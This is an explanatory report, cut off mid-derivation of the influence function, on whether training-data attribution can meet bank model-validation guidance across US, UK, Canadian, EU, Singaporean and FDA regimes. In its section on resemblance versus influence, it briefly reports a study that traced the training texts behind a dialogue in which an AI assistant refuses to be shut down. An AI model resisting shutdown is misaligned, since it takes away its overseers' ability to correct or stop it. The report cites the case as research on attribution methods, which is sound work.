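# Can training-data attribution meet the validation demands regulators place on high-stakes models?

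## What it means to validate a model

A bank model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate the bank acts on, such as the chance that a loan applicant will default or the price of a bond. Model validation means checking whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. US supervisors have written guidance on validation since the 1990s, thinking mostly of statistical models that take a modest number of inputs and output a number. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit that description well. Researchers have developed two kinds of methods that might provide some of the evidence a validator would want. Training-data attribution ("attribution" for short) estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Mechanistic tools explain the behaviour in terms of the model's activations (the numbers it computes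 on the way to an output) and components (the parts that compute them).

### The credit scorecard and how it loses money

The credit scorecard is the easiest bank model to picture. It assigns points to facts about an applicant and adds them up. *About Credit Scorecards*, a guide from the software company MathWorks, gives residential status and time in the current job as examples of such facts. To build a scorecard, a lender takes the records of past borrowers, marks each account good or bad, and sets the points for each fact so that good accounts tend to have high totals. The lender then approves applicants who score above a cutoff.

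A scorecard can still rank applicants correctly after its estimates of their risk have become wrong. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives an example. In the data used to build the scorecard, a score of 200 went with 60 good accounts for each bad one. Later the same score goes with only 30, and the odds have dropped in step at the other scores. Developers often call a model valid as long as it ranks applicants correctly, and this scorecard still does. But the share of bad accounts at a score of 200 has doubled, from about 1.6% to 3.2%, and a bank that set its interest rates for the lower share now has to absorb the higher one.

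Banks can also lose money with a sound scorecard. OCC examiners had found banks applying scorecards to products and regions they weren't developed for, and the bulletin warns against scoring $1 million loans with a model for business loans under $250,000. Marketing can cause a subtler problem. If a bank mails an offer to everyone within a range of scores, and people at the weak end accept far more often than people at the strong end, total losses can exceed the plan even though borrowers at each score repay as the model predicted.

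Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, measured how inaccurate a model can become when conditions change after it is fitted. They fitted a standard default model to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs were the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate and a few other loan terms. Without updating the model, they used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted, more than twice the predicted rate. The prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low for those loans and 25.5 points too low for loans from 2006.

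Falling house prices explain part of the later gap but not the one for 2004, since prices kept rising for two years after those loans were made. Rajan and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in lenders' behaviour. Lenders had begun to sell most of their loans to investors, who saw only the recorded numbers, so lenders had little reason to find out anything else, such as whether an applicant's job looked shaky. As a result, two borrowers with the same credit score, one in 1998 and one in 2004, were not equally good risks. When Rajan and colleagues ran a similar test on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before such sales became common in that part of the market, the average error was close to zero. A validator who read the model's documentation carefully in 2000 would have found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with later defaults could reveal the problem, and those take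 two years to observe.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC published its first general guidance on validation in 2000, two years after the collapse of the hedge fund LTCM, a famous example of what an unchecked assumption can do. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) recounts a typical trade, in which the fund bought corporate debt and hedged with government debt, assuming a correlation of about 96% between the two positions. At 85%, the trade would have been more than twice as volatile as planned. The actual correlation had been as low as 75% in 1992.

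The financial crisis of 2007–2009 supplied many more cases. Large banks used models to estimate how much capital they needed to survive a very bad year. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, a quarter went on to lose at least one and a half times the estimated amount. Brown and colleagues, who are consultants and long-time model builders, blame poor controls as well as ignorance. Specialists knew the weaknesses of the Gaussian copula, the formula that much of the industry used to estimate how likely many loans were to default together, but banks relied on it without proper controls.

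On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance that went beyond validation to cover model risk management as a whole. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The full text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives as reasons that banks were applying models to more complex products and with more ambitious scope, and that new capital rules had pushed them further in that direction. Supervisors were very concerned about misuse. In the OCC's press release (2011), its chief economist, Mark Levonian, said that "most car accidents are the fault of the drivers, not the cars", and attributed many recent problems to improper use and weak internal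 governance.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. The three agencies jointly replaced it on 17 April 2026, fifteen years after its release, citing supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same guidance to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the 1997 scorecard bulletin.

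The revision is looser. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists what was removed, including the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year and the specific duties of boards. The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The "demands" of validation therefore describe sound practice, and a bank does not break a rule merely by departing from it.

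### The parts of validation

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies kept the three parts of validation from the 2011 guidance. Conceptual soundness is the quality of a model's design, assumptions, data selection and developmental testing, which the bank should support with documented evidence. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring repeatedly checks that a model in use still performs as expected when conditions change.

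Alongside these stands a principle about people, effective challenge: critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

### Does text count as an estimate?

All of this applies to "models", which the agencies now define more narrowly. In 2011 the term covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". In 2026 the agencies required the method to be "complex", dropped the word "mathematical", and expressly excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A scorecard with a statistical basis fits both definitions, but a rule such as "flag every cash deposit above $10,000" fits the 2026 one poorly.

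The revision kept the phrase "quantitative estimates." A language model arguably produces nothing but such estimates, though this is not obvious because its output is text. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and software then produces the text by picking words according to those probabilities. Picking words fits under the reporting component in the 2011 text, in which the Federal Reserve and OCC divided a model into an input component, a processing component that makes the estimates, and a reporting component that translates them into useful business information.

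The probabilities in this argument concern which word comes next, and no bank bases a loan on that. The agencies had in mind estimates of values and predictions of events. It seems more sensible to look at how the system is used. A language model that summarises a loan file produces prose that the bank could not compare with any later event. If a loan officer asks the same system for the applicant's chance of default, or for a risk grade from 1 to 10, the answer is an estimate in every sense that matters to the borrower, even though it is generated as text. Harder cases lie in between, such as a memo that calls an applicant's income "unstable" and leads the officer to refuse the loan. In 2011 the supervisors treated an approach with qualitative output as outside the definition of a model but still wanted a rigorous control process for it. In 2026 they avoided the question by explicitly excluding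 generative AI from the guidance.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. Training starts with random values for the parameters and improves them step by step using a large body of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words).

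Each step needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, and this is the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and parameters $\theta$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If that probability was 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the sum; if it was 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training nudges every parameter a little way against its entry, takes the next batch of text, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

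Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining uses trillions of words of general text, much of it from the web, and produces a model that can plausibly continue any passage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as questions with good answers or a bank's own credit memos. The finished parameter values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect its activations and compute gradients.

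Many customers do not have a model's weights. The developer keeps them on its own machines and offers access through an interface, where the customer sends text and receives text, sometimes with a few of the probabilities attached. For a bank, this is a vendor model, one it buys or rents from another company, often without access to the weights or the training data. Limited access was a problem before language models. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, but say the principles of model risk management still apply.

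By contrast, a scorecard with 15 documented variables is a table of 75 numbers if each variable has five bands. A validator can read it in a few minutes and check why each entry is there, what the data showed, and whether past borrowers resemble current applicants. The training data has one row per borrower and a column recording who repaid, so it is clear what to examine for each check.

A language model has no such table. No single parameter stands for income or time in a job, and nobody chose the variables. The data are just as hard to review. Reading nonstop at 250 words a minute, a person would need about 7,600 years to get through one trillion words. Nearly all of that text has nothing to do with lending, and it has no column recording who repaid a loan. The developer can document how it collected the text and how the network is laid out, but that documentation would not show whether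 the model treats seasonal workers fairly.

### Two questions about one output

Suppose a bank's language model drafts a credit memo and describes an applicant with seasonal work as unreliable. A validator would want to know what caused that description. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a common form to the methods for answering such questions. Each method takes one output and scores how much each of a set of possible causes contributed to it. The causes can be parts of the input, such as the words of the application. They can also be in the training data or inside the network, where a validator cannot simply look.

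Attribution is used to find which data made the model behave this way. It scores every training example for its influence on the output. In this case, the highest scores might go to a set of old underwriting manuals, or to thousands of web pages that each had a slight influence. Mechanistic tools are used to find what computation produced the output. They score the components that were active while the model wrote the memo, and might show that the word "unreliable" depended on something inside the network that responds to gaps in employment, or on something that responds to the applicant's postcode.

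## Which supervisory rules reach language models now

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance in footnote 3 of SR 26-2 because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, with little human direction. All other AI stays in scope, so the guidance can cover one system but not another that does the same job. For example, if a bank predicts default with a machine-learning model made of decision trees and also has a language model grade the same applicants from 1 to 10, the guidance covers only the decision-tree model.

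The line between generative and ordinary AI is sometimes hard to draw. An engineer can take a language model, remove the part that computes a probability for every possible next word, and train the rest to output a single number, the chance that a borrower defaults. That system no longer generates text, so it may count as ordinary AI. The agencies give no definition of "generative" that would settle the question.

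Banks still have to govern tools the guidance doesn't cover. In the same footnote, the agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for those tools. A bank could validate its language model as thoroughly as a scorecard, or it could decide that having a loan officer read each memo is enough. SR 26-2 would give an examiner little basis for objecting to the second choice.

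### How much force the federal guidance has

Models inside the scope don't face binding requirements either. The agencies call the guidance unenforceable and promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Bank examiners usually get problems fixed through such criticism. They write up a weakness, management has to fix it, and the matter rarely reaches a court or the public. Under SR 26-2, an examiner needs some other ground for objecting if a bank never compared a scorecard's predictions with later defaults.

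The agencies keep two such grounds, violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of "unsafe or unsound", centred on practices likely to do material harm to a bank's financial condition. A default-risk model that underprices a large mortgage portfolio could meet that test. A language model that rejects seasonal workers' loan applications for bad reasons probably wouldn't, because the applicants bear most of the harm. They would have to rely on violations of law. Laws against discrimination and laws on the reasons a lender must give for a refusal apply whatever software the bank uses.

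The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is relevant to a smaller bank mainly if the bank depends on many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking.

For the models they cover, the agencies describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand the "development data" behind a vendor model, though they concede the vendor may not share it. Language models rented from their developers are about the hardest vendor models to understand in this way, but footnote 3 excludes them.

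The consultancy Protiviti (2026) reported in May that the agencies had committed to issuing a request for information on AI models. US agencies use such requests to collect comments before they decide whether to write rules or guidance. There was no sign of the request by mid-November 2026.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. Examiners had little written guidance before that. In April the OCC had withdrawn its examination booklet on model risk along with the 2011 guidance (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

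The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" in the title to mean everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with that technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term covers even a modest fraud filter. The term comes from an executive order published in October 2026. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any person, so the title is misleading for readers who know that usage. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

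The OCC lists credit decisions first among the activities the new framework covers. It also notes that SR 26-2's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is "more applicable" to the systems footnote 3 excludes. National banks therefore have a federal text on language models.

The OCC's framework has little legal force. It sets no expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks don't have to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Still, banks typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A bank that knows what an examiner may ask has good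 reason to prepare an answer. But if the answer is poor, the examiner can't point to a standard in the framework that the bank has failed to meet.

#### The six pillars, applied to a credit memo

The OCC groups sixteen components under the six pillars of purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A language model that drafts credit memos for loan officers can serve as an example.

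Under purpose, the bank would record that the model drafts memos but doesn't decide applications, and would list the files the model may read. Under risk, it would ask how a wrong memo could affect applicants and the bank. Control is the broadest category, covering human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity. Oversight covers who monitors the model and who is accountable for it. Resilience covers what the lending department does when the model fails. Assurance is evidence that the controls keep working, and the OCC includes testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge in this category.

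How strict all this should be depends on the consequences of failure. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify an application by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

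The credit memo formally counts as internal drafting, which the OCC gives as an example of lower risk. But if officers usually follow the memo, a bad description in it can lead the bank to deny someone a loan. A bank that classified the tool by type of task would give it light controls, but it might not if it looked at how often officers overrule the memo.

#### Model risk, data and independent checks

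The OCC says established model risk principles may be "instructive" for language models. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC gives these reasons for adapting them: language models can give different answers to the same question, they change quickly, and many banks depend on outside companies that update them continuously. A validator who tests a language model in January may find that the vendor has replaced it twice by June, whereas a scorecard would still be the same.

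The data governance component includes lineage (the record of where data came from and what was done to it), quality, and representativeness (whether the data resemble the cases the model will be used on). The OCC applies these ideas throughout a system's life and to new data that the system produces, such as prompts, outputs and logs. A bank can document its own loan files and prompts fairly easily. The developer's pretraining text is part of the same life cycle, so an examiner could reasonably ask about it, but the bank may have no documentation to provide. The OCC also lists provenance and explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when classifying a system's risk.

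The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing can likewise vary with the materiality of the use, and high-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation. The OCC suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This makes sense for lending, because a memo tool could be accurate on 99% of applications and still make serious errors on one unusual group.

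These components use "may" or "could" with nearly every verb. An examiner can ask about data lineage, and a bank can reply that it considered the matter and chose human review instead. The components don't require the bank to have asked the developer for the data.

### State examiners and routine questions

State supervisors produced a guide first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking agencies, released a resource for examiners who assess AI. The resource covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, according to the association's release, carried by Targeted News Service. Many consumer lenders are state-licensed nonbanks, and the federal guidance on model risk doesn't address them.

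The resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). It covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, many of them small and most below the $30 billion line. A small state bank could therefore face more specific questions about its language model than the largest US banks would under SR 26-2. By November, states were bringing AI into routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

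Federal examiners were asking banks about AI before the OCC put any questions in writing. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners had started to raise it in routine examinations by June. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators had asked banks, among other things, whether they used Chinese technology, whether AI agents helped to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

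These are mostly questions about security and stability. A bank could answer all of them well and still not know whether its language model treats applicants fairly.

### Britain, Canada and the euro area

Other supervisors defined models more broadly, so they didn't have to decide whether text counts as an estimate. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, published its *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. The PRA defines a model much as the US agencies did in 2011, except that the output can be qualitative. A language model is a statistical method, so if it writes a memo calling an applicant's income "unstable", that memo is the output of a model under the PRA's definition.

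SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It sets expectations rather than rules, but the PRA can press banks to meet them. Each bank should name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management, and UK law lets the PRA hold senior managers personally to account.

The PRA also expects developers to show that their data suit the model's purpose and represent the customers it will be used on, without inappropriate bias. That test works for a scorecard but is odd for a language model, since general web text doesn't represent a bank's applicants. A bank could apply the test to its fine-tuning data, say 20,000 of its own credit memos, but it would then have examined only a tiny fraction of what shaped the model.

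Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23, *Model Risk Management*, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning and is broad enough to cover language models. OSFI expects institutions to know where a model's data came from and whether the data are fit for purpose. Like the PRA, OSFI uses such expectations in supervision but does not treat each departure from them as an offence.

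The ECB's *Guide to Internal Models*, revised in July 2025, is narrower and covers the models that large euro-area banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank needs the ECB's permission before it can use such a model. The guide isn't law, but it explains how the ECB interprets EU capital rules, which are. The 2025 revision added a section on machine learning, which asks banks to justify a model's complexity by its performance and to be able to explain its results. EU capital rules also require the data behind a model to represent the bank's actual borrowers. A bank would have to satisfy the ECB on these points before using a language model's risk grades in its capital calculation, but not before using a language model only to draft memos.

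*Managing Explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They note that guidance on model risk seldom mentions explainability by name but usually presupposes it, since nobody can document or validate a model without some account of how it works. Complex AI models may not be able to meet such expectations. Methods that explain a model after the fact can be inaccurate or unstable, giving different explanations for nearly identical cases. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models where performance is clearly better, provided that banks add safeguards and supervisors limit the use of such models where the stakes are high, as in capital calculations.

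That concession would let a bank use other controls to make up for weak evidence about a model's inner workings. Supervisors would then have to decide which controls are good enough.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the only regime here that directly binds lenders in their ordinary consumer business. It classes AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Fraud detection is exempt, and the category does not cover loans to companies.

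A provider of a high-risk system must document how the system works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also record where the training data came from and how it prepared them, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, and examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender would need to confirm which date applies before planning.

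The memo-drafting model may count as high-risk under the Act. There is an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for someone else's assessment, and a bank might claim it because the officer makes the decision. But the exception never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or economic situation. A memo about whether an applicant is likely to repay comes very close to profiling.

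A bank that uses a general chatbot for credit scoring can itself become the system's legal provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose that the developer didn't intend. The bank then takes on the provider's duties about training data without having the data. The Act requires the original developer to cooperate unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its product.

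Separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models help a little. Since August 2025, developers releasing new models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content and give companies that build on the model some information about the type and origin of the data. Under the Commission's template, a large developer lists the top 10% of the internet domains it collected text from, ranked by the amount of content. A validator could learn from this list that a model was trained on text from a certain personal finance forum. The list wouldn't show which posts were used or whether any of them affected how the model describes seasonal workers.

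### Singapore

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* for all financial institutions. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. It would then apply controls over data, fairness, explainability, human oversight and outside suppliers in proportion to those ratings. Institutions would have a twelve-month transition period after the final version is issued. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's overall risk.

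Rating reliance is useful because it distinguishes a memo that an officer skims from one that the officer nearly always follows. The tool's name and its place in the workflow would not show this difference.

### How the US drug regulator handles the same problem

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new drugs, and companies increasingly support their applications with AI. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance with a framework for judging whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, writes a plan for establishing credibility, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate.

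In this framework, risk depends on the model's influence on the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one FDA example, a company wants a model to predict which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction to a drug, so that they can go home after a dose while the others stay under observation. The model alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. An error could still affect patients, but the manufacturer also tests a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence on the decision.

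The same reasoning would apply to the credit memo. A bank could reduce the model's influence by having officers read the file and record their own view before they see the memo. That would lower the risk without requiring anyone to learn more about the model.

The FDA also wants a description of the data used to develop a model, including how the company collected and processed them and why they are relevant and reliable. The draft is no more binding than SR 26-2, but a drug company needs the FDA's approval, which the agency can withhold if the evidence is weak. No US bank supervisor approves a lending model before a bank uses it. Under SR 26-2 the bank generally validates the model itself before first use, though an urgent business need can justify starting early with extra controls.

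### Sensible restraint, or a gap?

Supporters of the US exclusion mostly point to the pace of change. Regulators have signalled that generative AI is developing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, as Stanley writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), though Stanley's main point is that banks must face the risks anyway. The previous guidance lasted fifteen years, and a text about the chatbots of 2024 would already look dated. Harker writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners also have usable tools without new rules. Another argument is that a bank would waste a lot of effort if it had to validate a tool for summarising meetings as if it were a credit model. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that low-risk uses of AI should get a lighter touch,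 as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

Critics see a gap in the rules where the stakes are highest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure shows little about banks, and the rise must have started from very few cases, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Citing risks from AI, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner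 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests for language models, but a weaker reason to exclude them altogether. The PRA and OSFI cover them through a broad definition and general principles, which don't go out of date with each new model. Footnote 3 also fits poorly with the OCC's framework. In April the agencies drew the line by type of technology, while in November the OCC suggested that a bank may classify risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication. By that standard, a language model that influences credit decisions belongs with the scorecard, and the meeting summariser can have lighter oversight.

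The critics' case is also limited, because a British bank has to validate its language model but has no better methods for doing so than an American one. If no available method can show that a model's design is sound, applying the rules to more models may do little more than lengthen the documentation. How much the gap in coverage matters therefore depends on what the technical tools can show.

### What each regime asks for

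When regulators ask about training data, they want a description of the origin and quality of the whole collection, and of how well it represents the people concerned. They don't ask a bank to show which training examples led to a particular output, which is the question attribution addresses. A bank could use attribution to support its answers, but none of these demands requires it.

| Regime | Binding? | Covers language models? | Asks for training-data evidence? |
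|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No, and non-compliance alone brings no criticism | No | Yes for models in scope, including vendor models |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | No, a guide for examiners | Yes | Optional; examiners may consider data lineage |
| State examiners' playbook (US) | No, a resource for examiners | Yes | Not clear |
| PRA SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectation, not a rule | Yes, through its broad definition | Yes: suitability, representativeness, bias |
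| OSFI E-23 (Canada) | Supervisory expectation, from May 2027 | Yes, through its broad definition | Yes: origin and fitness for purpose |
| ECB guide (euro area) | The guide isn't, but the capital rules it interprets are | Only if they feed into capital calculations | Yes: representativeness |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Yes; set for August 2026, delay to December 2027 proposed | Yes, when they assess individuals | Yes: origin, preparation, bias, representativeness |
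| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, for new models since August 2025 | Yes | Yes, from the developer: a summary of content and information on origin |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | No; proposed in November 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Yes, as part of controls over data |
| FDA framework (US, drugs) | No; draft of January 2025, but the FDA must approve the drug | Yes, when they support a drug application | Yes: collection, processing, relevance, reliability |

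## What training-data attribution estimates

Training-data attribution estimates how a model would behave if it had been trained without certain data. For example, attributing a credit memo that calls a seasonal worker "unreliable" to an old underwriting manual means claiming that the model would have been less likely to write that word if the developer had trained it without the manual. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this removal test as the gold standard, but infeasible to compute exactly because it takes a new training run for every example. Attribution methods try to estimate the result with less retraining, or none.

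### Resemblance, records and citations

People often mistake three other things for attribution: a resemblance between the output and some training text, a record of where the training data came from, and a citation to a document the system looked up while answering.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds training text that resembles a model's response. The institute publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, and the tool compares a response with all of it, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. To make this fast, an index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, so the tool can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest, and retrieves up to ten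 documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. For a response of about 450 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found ten documents containing the same words. The developer could probably delete any one of them without changing the answer, because the other nine would remain. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. They assume only that matching text is likely to be influential. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that a highlighted passage may never occur as a whole in the training data, because the tool merges overlapping matches before it highlights them.

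Text can also be influential without resembling the output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated which training texts had influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but had little else to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts included a scene from a novel about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, which a word search would have missed.

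Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two ideas on factual sentences. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their own attribution method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. Confusingly, they use "attribution" only for passages that state the fact and call the causal effect "influence". A bank buying a product advertised as doing attribution should check which one the seller means.

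Supervisors call a provenance record data lineage. The developer makes it while collecting the data, and it stays true whether or not a given document ever affects an output. Matching text afterwards is a poor substitute. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found that each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files shared. On longer snippets, the true source no longer ranked first.

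Citations come from systems that search a database and add the results to the model's input before it writes. A memo tool might retrieve and cite the bank's lending policy this way, and deleting the policy from the database could change the next memo without retraining. But the citation can't show why the model, given that policy and that applicant, wrote "unreliable". That tendency may come from the weights, and so from the training data.

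### The leave-one-out effect

Suppose the developer has $n$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and write $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta),$$

where $\arg\min$ means the value of $\theta$ that makes the expression smallest. Let $\theta^*_{-z}$ be the parameters that training would find without $z$, and let $f(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour in question. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

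$$\Delta_z = f(\theta^*_{-z}) - f(\theta^*).$$

Researchers usually take $f$ to be the model's loss on the output they want to explain, which they call the query. A positive effect then means the output would be less likely without $z$.

For a credit memo, this choice of $f$ is too broad because it covers every word, including stock phrases. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem in tests of grammar by scoring each training example on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, then taking the difference between the scores. A validator could likewise measure how much more probable "unreliable" is than "seasonal" at the same point in the memo. Some behaviours, such as a generally grudging tone, can't be reduced to one word. For these, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround in which the model writes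 several answers, a second model grades each for the behaviour, and the grades go into a loss that attribution can use.

Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same examples produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains that most attribution methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. It proposes studying one specific model instead, by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data so that the output depends only on the data. A validator mainly needs the estimate for the model the bank is using, though the average is more informative about the version that replaces it.

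### Deriving the influence function

Finding $\Delta_z$ for every example would take $n$ retrainings. The influence function replaces them with a formula. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimate is to single data points, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation, which Sindlinger and colleagues set out in full, treats removal as a gradual change. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training:

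$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)\right].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. Every example already has weight $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ and gives $\theta^*_{-z}$.

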